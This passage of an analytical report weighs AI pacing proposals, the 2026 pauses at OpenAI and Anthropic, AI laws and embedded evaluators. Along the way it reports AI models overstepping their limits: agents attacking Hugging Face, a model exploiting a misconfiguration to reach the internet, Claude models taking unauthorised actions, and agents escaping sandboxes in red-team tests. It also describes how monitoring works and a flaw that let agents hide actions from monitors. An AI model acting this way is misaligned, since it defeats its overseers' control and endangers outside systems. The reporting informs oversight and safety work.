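This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it rests on three assumptions that make the losses in the table too high. The first is that researchers would otherwise start using the model on the day its training ended. If a lab already spends ten days on tests before internal use, a 14-day wait adds only four days. The second is that the speed of research determines when the next model arrives, although the length of a long training run depends on the chips. The third is that nobody rearranges the work, but researchers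 could use the wait for tasks that need the new model least, or for safety research, which Anthropic exempts.

METR's factor of two is usually the wrong value for $g$, which measures only the gain from one model to the next. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace before October 2025, and several models contributed to the change. If three successive models contributed equally to a doubling, each made research about 1.26 times as fast as the one before. The row for 1.25 is therefore probably closer to Anthropic's position in 2026 than the row for 2. The best evidence for a higher value is the Slack polls, in which self-reported productivity doubled within months, but METR gave those very little weight.

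A wait of a given length also slows progress more when the cycle is shorter. In February, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* put the time between new models at 3 to 4 months, down from 6 to 9 before reasoning models, and suggested that automated research might cut it to 1 or 2. Anthropic may already be near that pace internally. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, though these may not have been successive generations in which each model helped build the next. On a 45-day cycle with $g$ at 1.25, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 6% instead of 2%. A 90-day wait would be longer than the cycle itself, so researchers would have to work with models more than one generation old.

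The best argument for a waiting period is that it slows progress little while AI is only a modest help, and more as AI takes over the research. If each new model were so much better that the old one's work hardly counted, the time lost would approach the full length of the wait, as if research had stopped completely. Each generation would then take at least about as long as the wait. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, which fits Amodei's phrase "speed limit" well, but a 14-day wait would allow about 26, so it would hardly limit the pace.

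A wait also helps safety researchers because they can use the new model from the start, while capability researchers can't. If the model doubles safety researchers' speed too, they do as much work in a 90-day wait as they would have done in 180 days without it, while capability researchers do 90 days' worth. This would help safety research catch up even if the next model came out almost on time. It works only if the lab is strict about what counts as safety research, since a better method of training a model to follow instructions can also make it more capable.

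None of this quickly adds up to "an extra year or two". With $g$ at 2, eight 90-day waits gain almost a year, but the eight 165-day cycles take more than three and a half years. With $g$ at 1.25, gaining a year takes about twenty generations. If Amodei wants an extra year before models reach critical abilities, and expects them to reach those abilities soon, most of that year must come from longer waits or from the power to halt training.

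### Häggström's objection

Häggström had already criticised the September essay. He compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 when he should stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström revised the 50 to 85.

He chose that speed to make a point, but it matches the table surprisingly well. Slowing from 90 to 85 is a cut of about 6%, which is how much a 14-day wait would slow progress if the new model doubles the speed of research. Munster's car comparison implies a cut of 2.5%, about the same as the effect of the wait if $g$ is 1.25. So an investor who expects the business to carry on and a critic who fears human extinction give similarly small estimates of the voluntary measure's effect.

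If anything, Häggström is too generous to Anthropic. His figure of 84 extra days over six generations assumes, as he says, that no progress happens during the waits. If researchers keep working with the old model, six waits of 14 days add about 17 days when $g$ is 1.25 and 42 days when it is 2. Six waits of 90 days would add between 108 and 270 days.

Amodei doesn't claim much for the 14 days either, calling them an experiment and "a first small step towards a speed limit". The Straits Times reports his view that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work immediately on its successor. A trial would also require Anthropic to decide which research the wait covers and check that staff follow the rule, and lawmakers could learn from what went wrong. But Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless rivals have to do the same. Häggström argues that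 a company that believes it may destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

Amodei's answer depends on a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that when candidates tell rival companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies soon become much more interested in that practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic leads the field, and admits that leading also accelerates the field. The theory applies reasonably well to a 14-day wait, because a rival can copy it without losing much. It applies much less well to a 90-day wait, because a company that waits that long could lose customers, which may be why Amodei wants a law for the longer wait.

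Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of the strategy. He thinks that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that its example draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to behave well. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that, instead of limiting the speed of development, would ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). These critics accept that restraint can change what companies build, and disagree with Amodei mostly about how much restraint is enough.

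Häggström is right that the 14-day wait would gain almost no time. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain a noticeable amount even at today's likely value of $g$, and a large amount if AI came to do most of the research.

### Where the two views part

People who expect little to change and people who expect later timelines disagree about four questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

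- **Do companies hold back in fact?** Munster expected no measurable retreat. A pause counts against him if it postponed a model or slowed the research behind it, and much less if staff simply worked on something else for a few weeks.
- **Do binding rules reach the research itself?** A law that covers only products on sale would let a lab comply fully and still build its next model on schedule. Amodei's proposal depends on rules for training and internal use, which are harder for regulators to observe.
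- **Does money follow capability?** Leung and Tan expect spending to continue if models improve more slowly. Amodei's argument doesn't need spending to fall. But if revenue depends on having the newest model, a lab that slows will lose money and may not slow for long.
- **Do rivals fill the gap?** Restraint at one lab delays the frontier only if other labs slow down too or are too far behind to overtake it. A rival two months behind could cancel most of the benefit of a six-month delay, whether it is in California or in China.

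## What the pauses and delays of 2026 changed inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work in 2026, which provides a short record for checking Munster's forecast that no company would measurably back off. Nearly all of that record consists of statements by the companies, which chose what to disclose and when. Outsiders have confirmed only parts of it.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
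|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
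| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date; announced 30 November |

### OpenAI's summer halt

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI wrote that it restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then went through the other jobs one by one. The disruption lasted longer than the two weeks without RL. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

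The largest RL run restarted on 28 August, at most about six weeks after it stopped, and Axios reported the release of Astra six days later. OpenAI explained that the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, which is why Astra could be released so soon after the restart. The two-week pause interrupted some training for Astra itself, so customers may have received it a little late, but most of the delay probably affected later versions.

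Research continued in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold. By then, the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day to run them, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. OpenAI noted that the median researcher had made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year.

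These figures are evidence that research continued through the summer. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, because researchers who can't start a large run may start more small ones, and small experiments can't show whether an idea works at full scale.

The halt changed which research came first at OpenAI. The company moved safety and alignment jobs to the new systems before other work, so some safety researchers probably regained access to Astra sooner than colleagues working on making models more capable. Amodei's waiting period would deliberately give safety researchers the same advantage.

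OpenAI's new monitoring may slow research more than the pause did, because it is permanent. The company previously focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs. It now monitors all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by Astra. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

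OpenAI put the cost at roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors. Suppose that such inference makes up a share $f$ of the compute a lab uses for research. The same research then needs $1 + 0.2f$ times as much compute, so a fixed stock of chips can do only

$$\frac{1}{1+0.2f}$$

as much work. If $f$ is one fifth, the lab loses about 4% of its work, or two weeks in a year. If $f$ is one half, it loses 9%, or nearly five weeks. OpenAI's actual share isn't public, some of this monitoring existed before July, and progress doesn't fall in exact proportion to compute. Still, a safeguard that few people outside the company would notice could easily cost more research time each year than the two-week pause that made the news.

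### The September pause and the shelved Astra

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, a Russian report, gives 20 September, which fits much better with the 11-day pause that followed.

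This pause was broader than the one in summer. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with inference that used tools. It resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought its most advanced training was still on hold.

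Staff spent part of the pause testing their own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted research environments. Some succeeded. Agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many websites, so finding it had some value for people outside the company.

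The most lasting change was to training. The Geek reports that OpenAI's frontier models now learn to browse and search on a stored copy of the web. This removes one way for a model to reach outside systems during training, but the model may learn less about sites that change as it uses them.

It is less clear whether the pause fixed the original problem. OpenAI found and repaired several weaknesses but couldn't establish exactly how the model had got out. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had reviewed OpenAI's systems and found, among other things, a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two groups hadn't verified this.

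The two RL pauses lasted a total of 25 days in the roughly eleven weeks between the July attack and 1 October. They didn't cover exactly the same models, but OpenAI went without some of its most advanced RL training for nearly a third of that time.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in late September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The company still put GPT-6.1 Sol on sale. By Thanksgiving, it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, so customers who wanted a better Astra waited at most about two months longer than planned.

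Shelving the model delayed the release, which was costly if customers went to a competitor in the meantime. The effect on research is harder to guess, because the developers of version 6.2 could learn from the shelved model's failures and may have reused much of the work that went into it.

Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had presented Meta as OpenAI's opposite. Meta kept releasing strong models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which the newly released Muse Spark 1.3 scored above Astra. The delay suggests that a company can see no need for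 an industry-wide slowdown and still hold back a product it considers unsafe. It provides very little evidence about whether Meta's research slowed.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay, when it held back Mythos from February to June, came before anyone was talking much about pacing. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It lasted much longer than the six weeks that made headlines in November, but it delayed a release and not necessarily research.

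In summer Anthropic went further and paused some training for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. The pause covered its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some pretraining researchers also worked on safeguards and security. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

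The pause did not cause all of this. Fortune (2026) reports that the 150 engineers began moving in April, well before the attack on Hugging Face. Product engineers mostly build what customers see, so their absence was more likely to delay a feature than a more capable model. According to METR, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so the company could still complete models around the time of the pause.

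The autumn measures took more people away from frontier research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had moved, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. They are a small part of a company that has recruited thousands of people, but they would otherwise be training the next Claude or making it run efficiently. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because some pretraining staff would have had less to do while the large run was on hold.

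Amodei said that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a scale he described as typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The figure is good evidence that staff did a lot of security work, but much weaker evidence of how safe the systems now are, because it doesn't show how serious the issues were. One flaw that exposed the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) could matter more than thousands of minor ones.

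Several of the changes will outlast the delay. Anthropic has set up computing clusters with very restricted access. Staff must now use them to train and run especially sensitive models, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It also assesses whether a significant new algorithm is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training, which could slightly slow the development of every later model.

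Press accounts of the delay explain where the staff went but not how the chips were used. Anthropic could have shifted computing power meant for pretraining to serving customers, running more RL on existing models, or doing more small experiments. If it chose the experiments, the January run may start with better methods than a November run would have had, which would recover some of the lost time.

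Two other measures affect how Anthropic uses finished models. The company has paused new frontier releases until it is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, The Straits Times reports. This delay has received far less attention than the pause but may slow research more. Its effect depends on how long it lasts and how widely staff could already use the model.

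### How far to trust the dates

Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October is somewhat better evidence for the pretraining delay than an executive's essay. In it, the company had already told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Tech Trenches, otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

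The prospectus doesn't establish why the run was delayed. Amodei says that no security incident or credible concern about one caused the delay, and that Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard. Siegler (2026) had raised other explanations for the quiet at the frontier in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. The labs might have run short of computing power or wanted to control their spending before listing their shares. He also took seriously the possibility that they were alarmed by what their models could do.

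How much restraint the delay showed depends on the reason for it. If a shortage of chips would have pushed the run to January anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing by deciding to delay it. An embedded evaluator could check this fairly easily by comparing the original training schedule with the chips available in November. Without such a check, outsiders can be fairly confident that the run was delayed, but much less confident that safety was the only reason.

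WPXI reports that Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would give up half its lead. Comparing the delay with the lead is a sensible way to judge how far it sets the company back, but not whether it slows progress at the frontier of AI.

### Luria's test

Luria wanted to see Anthropic postpone its share listing or announce six months without pretraining. The listing was delayed by a month, but for commercial reasons, and the six-week delay to pretraining is less than a quarter of what he asked for. To reach six months, Anthropic would have to extend that delay from January into May, though Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety.

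OpenAI doesn't meet Luria's condition either. It stopped RL, evaluation and some inference, but it didn't mention a halt to pretraining when it announced these pauses. The condition doesn't count pauses like these at all.

Luria had good reason to remain unconvinced, but Munster was too dismissive, because both companies gave up weeks of planned work when falling behind could lose them customers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's pause in August might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Whether the lost weeks made capable models arrive later is a separate question.

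### Whether progress slowed

Customers would have seen little sign of a slowdown in the number of new models. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic released at least three major models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. In the first two months of the fourth quarter, they released at least four more: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic, and Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 from OpenAI. Google was also releasing new Gemini models.

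These counts are weak evidence because models are released some time after they are trained, and because a company can call a small improvement a new model. Anthropic's hold on general releases was also too recent at the end of November to affect the totals.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better measure because it accounts for how good the models are. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year Epoch found for the period since September 2024. Astra's score shows no sign of a slowdown, but it is a poor test of one because much of the model's training must have come before the pauses. OpenAI was already examining its hacking abilities by early August.

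Even a later model might not show the effect. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, a complete two-week stop would lower the score by about 0.6 points, and a six-week stop by about 1.7. For comparison, Epoch's score for OpenAI's older model o1 differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables. The index also moves in jumps because companies release models weeks or months apart, so one lucky training run could easily hide a loss of this size.

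Other measures differ on how far the frontier has moved. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called Astra a "generational leap", but the comparison Willison quotes put it level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61 points, and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Within days, Artificial Analysis revised its index, and Astra and Fable came out level at 53, although the models had not changed. The revision illustrates the difficulty Lambert raised on ChinaTalk when he argued that nobody can measure the frontier.

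He may be too pessimistic about detecting large changes. Several independent measures would probably show a halving of the pace within a year, but they couldn't reliably show a delay of a few weeks at one company.

Outsiders know even less about unreleased models. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before covers some of them, and also the months when Anthropic paused its RL environments. The pause could still have slowed research, because METR estimated an average over about a year, and a slowdown of several weeks in summer might not have changed that average much. Anthropic might also have improved its models even faster without the pause.

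The postponed pretraining run should eventually give a clearer answer, because a new generation of Claude depends on it. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. If Anthropic published dated perplexity figures for the new model and earlier ones, outsiders could see whether the new model had arrived later than the trend predicted, even before any product appeared.

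## What AI laws and outside evaluators have changed so far

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the pauses and delays of 2026 themselves, but several laws on frontier models were already in force or about to take effect, and by autumn outside evaluators were working inside both companies. The laws mostly require labs to document how they handle severe risks, publish part of that documentation, and report serious incidents. Some of these duties cover models before release, but no AI law in force gives a regulator an express power to stop a training run.

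| Law | Timing | Main duties | Step affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation, assessing and reducing severe risks | Development records, sale in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports | Internal use, release |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports | Mostly release |
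| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Outside audits | Checks on the lab's procedures |

### Duties that end in a document

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. All of them must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control. The office can demand documents, test a model itself and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

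At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, enough to make companies take the rules seriously. But a ban on selling a model in Europe wouldn't stop a lab from using it in California to build the next one. If the office traced a danger to how a lab trains its models, it might be able to order the lab to correct its training, but that reading of its powers is untested.

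The EU's AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about it. The duty to publish had applied for a year by then. This suggests that many companies will ignore even a simple disclosure rule while nobody can fine them, though the evidence doesn't come from a study of compliance.

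In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If a company's answers are inadequate, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate its model directly. The unit that would do this had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is enough to examine a few models closely, but probably not to follow every large training run at several labs.

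Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This requirement applies to the step that matters most in Amodei's argument, when researchers start using a new model before customers do. But developers send only a summary and don't have to wait for a response before using the model.

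New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois adds outside audits, and California's SB 813 also concerns independent verification. Unlike a published document, an audit can establish whether a lab follows its framework. But a lab can pass the audit and still start a risky training run if its framework permits it.

### A lawsuit that could reach further

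The legal action most likely to affect training relies on much older law. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. His office claims that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. An order that set conditions for testing or reinforcement learning would regulate OpenAI's internal work in a way that SB 53 doesn't.

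The financial penalties could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, OpenAI Group would owe $200,000, about what one of its heavier users of AI agents spends on computing in a month. But a court might count many more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

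No court has ruled on the claims. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the safeguards and technical reports OpenAI had produced since July.

### What Congress might add

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill that would go further on auditing than the state laws do. Licensed auditors would visit each large frontier lab every six months with full access to its records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They would check whether the lab had followed its own safety plan. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Over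 a year, that could reach $365 million, about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into several bills. The safety duties are now in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The duties could make a risky training run harder to hide, but the bill as Saxena describes it gives nobody the power to forbid one.

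Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger bill. Their September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a company shouldn't escape liability just because it complied with the law.

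Even a modest federal delay has met resistance. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that gives the government 30 days to review powerful models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after the industry and David Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Like other checks before release, neither version would necessarily delay research.

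Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. But at the start of December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the shape of any federal effort was still unclear and suggested that states might move faster.

### Promises without penalties

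The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers some steps that the statutes barely address. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and after release. Each company also promised an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure staff fix any problems, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

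The companies can interpret these promises loosely. The accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

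A company can easily change a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its safety policy. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic tied stronger safeguards to more capable models and promised to define the fourth level of risk by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level but hadn't published the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision.

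In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a more important promise, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later, Anthropic still delayed a pretraining run, citing security. So the company could show restraint without the pledge, but outsiders no longer had a stated condition under which to expect it.

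SB 53 makes such promises matter more because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But developers can change a framework if they publish the new version and explain the change. Because the law holds companies to their promises, it also gives them some reason to promise less. Competition seems a likelier motive for Anthropic's February change, but other labs will face the same temptation to promise less when they next revise their policies.

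### Outsiders inside the labs

Before 2026, an outside evaluator usually tested a finished model or reviewed what a company had written about it. For example, Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its own risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator embedded in a company can look for problems that the company hasn't written down.

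Anthropic has gone furthest in opening itself to outside evaluators. Six employees of the evaluator METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

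Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, and although it may still do careful work, it has more to lose from a damning report than METR, which doesn't accept payment for its evaluations.

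OpenAI signed up four assessors on 16 November, after Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-like access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to study whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, and may carry out a broader review of monitoring if the two sides agree on its scope.
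- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are useful questions, and three of the four assessors will look at training itself. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would discourage anyone who wanted to report a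 problem quietly.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That reply is fair for a pilot, but Altman had promised more than that. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access after Altman had promised access.

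The new arrangements have produced few public findings so far. METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, and found flaws in its monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's terms are better on disclosing redactions. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast came from an earlier, separate arrangement, according to a post by Anthropic's McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced.

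### Paperwork or groundwork

The laws and the accord have produced published frameworks, incident reports, and questions that companies must answer. The evidence that they have lengthened testing or delayed releases is much weaker. Both labs tightened their testing after their models broke into other organisations' systems, which would have been a strong reason to do so whatever the law required. The effect on European launches is also unclear. Meta withheld an advanced Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

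The direct costs look small for the leading companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, that is about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, and much of it would pay for work no law requires. By comparison, the monitoring that OpenAI added after the July attack could take several percent of its research capacity. Safeguards that change how researchers run experiments can evidently take far more of a lab's resources than documenting those safeguards does.

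The labs write their own frameworks and choose their own evaluators, which fits the view that AI regulation is mostly paperwork. In a November letter to EU leaders, three policy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding European duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use evaluations, market bans and fines if companies didn't answer its questions.

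The best reply is that later limits can't work without this information. To enforce a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, a regulator would have to know when training ended and whether anyone had used the model for research since. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably check both from internal records, but an assessor at OpenAI whose access covers a single training run probably couldn't. Enforcing a capability threshold is even more demanding, because someone must test unreleased models before the company decides what to do with them.

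California's lawsuit is early evidence for this reply. According to the complaint, the figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself, and the state now cites it in asking for changes to how the company works. Without such disclosures, Bonta might have had to build his case on the few attacks that victims had noticed. Other labs may learn from this to define incidents narrowly or investigate them less thoroughly. Mandatory reporting discourages narrow definitions, and an evaluator who can search the logs independently discourages weak investigations.

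Giving outside evaluators access still doesn't determine who acts on what they find. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic wrote that threshold, can revise it, and decides whether the company has crossed it.

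## Industries where approval or output is controlled: medicines, aircraft and nuclear power

In medicine, aviation and nuclear power, a regulator can stop a company from selling a drug, flying an aircraft or starting a reactor that it doesn't consider safe enough. Decades of records show how that power affected companies' timelines and daily work. The main difference from AI is that researchers can use a new model to build its successor, whereas a new drug does little to help chemists invent the next one. Delaying a drug's sale therefore costs the company money and makes patients wait, but it doesn't take a research tool away from anyone.

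### What the 1962 drug law did

Before 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within a fixed period, the company could start selling. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 removed that time limit and required evidence that the drug worked. Companies also had to submit animal results and a plan for human trials before giving a drug to anyone, and the FDA could change or stop the trials. The law therefore regulated much of a drug's development, while most AI laws don't regulate AI development to that extent.

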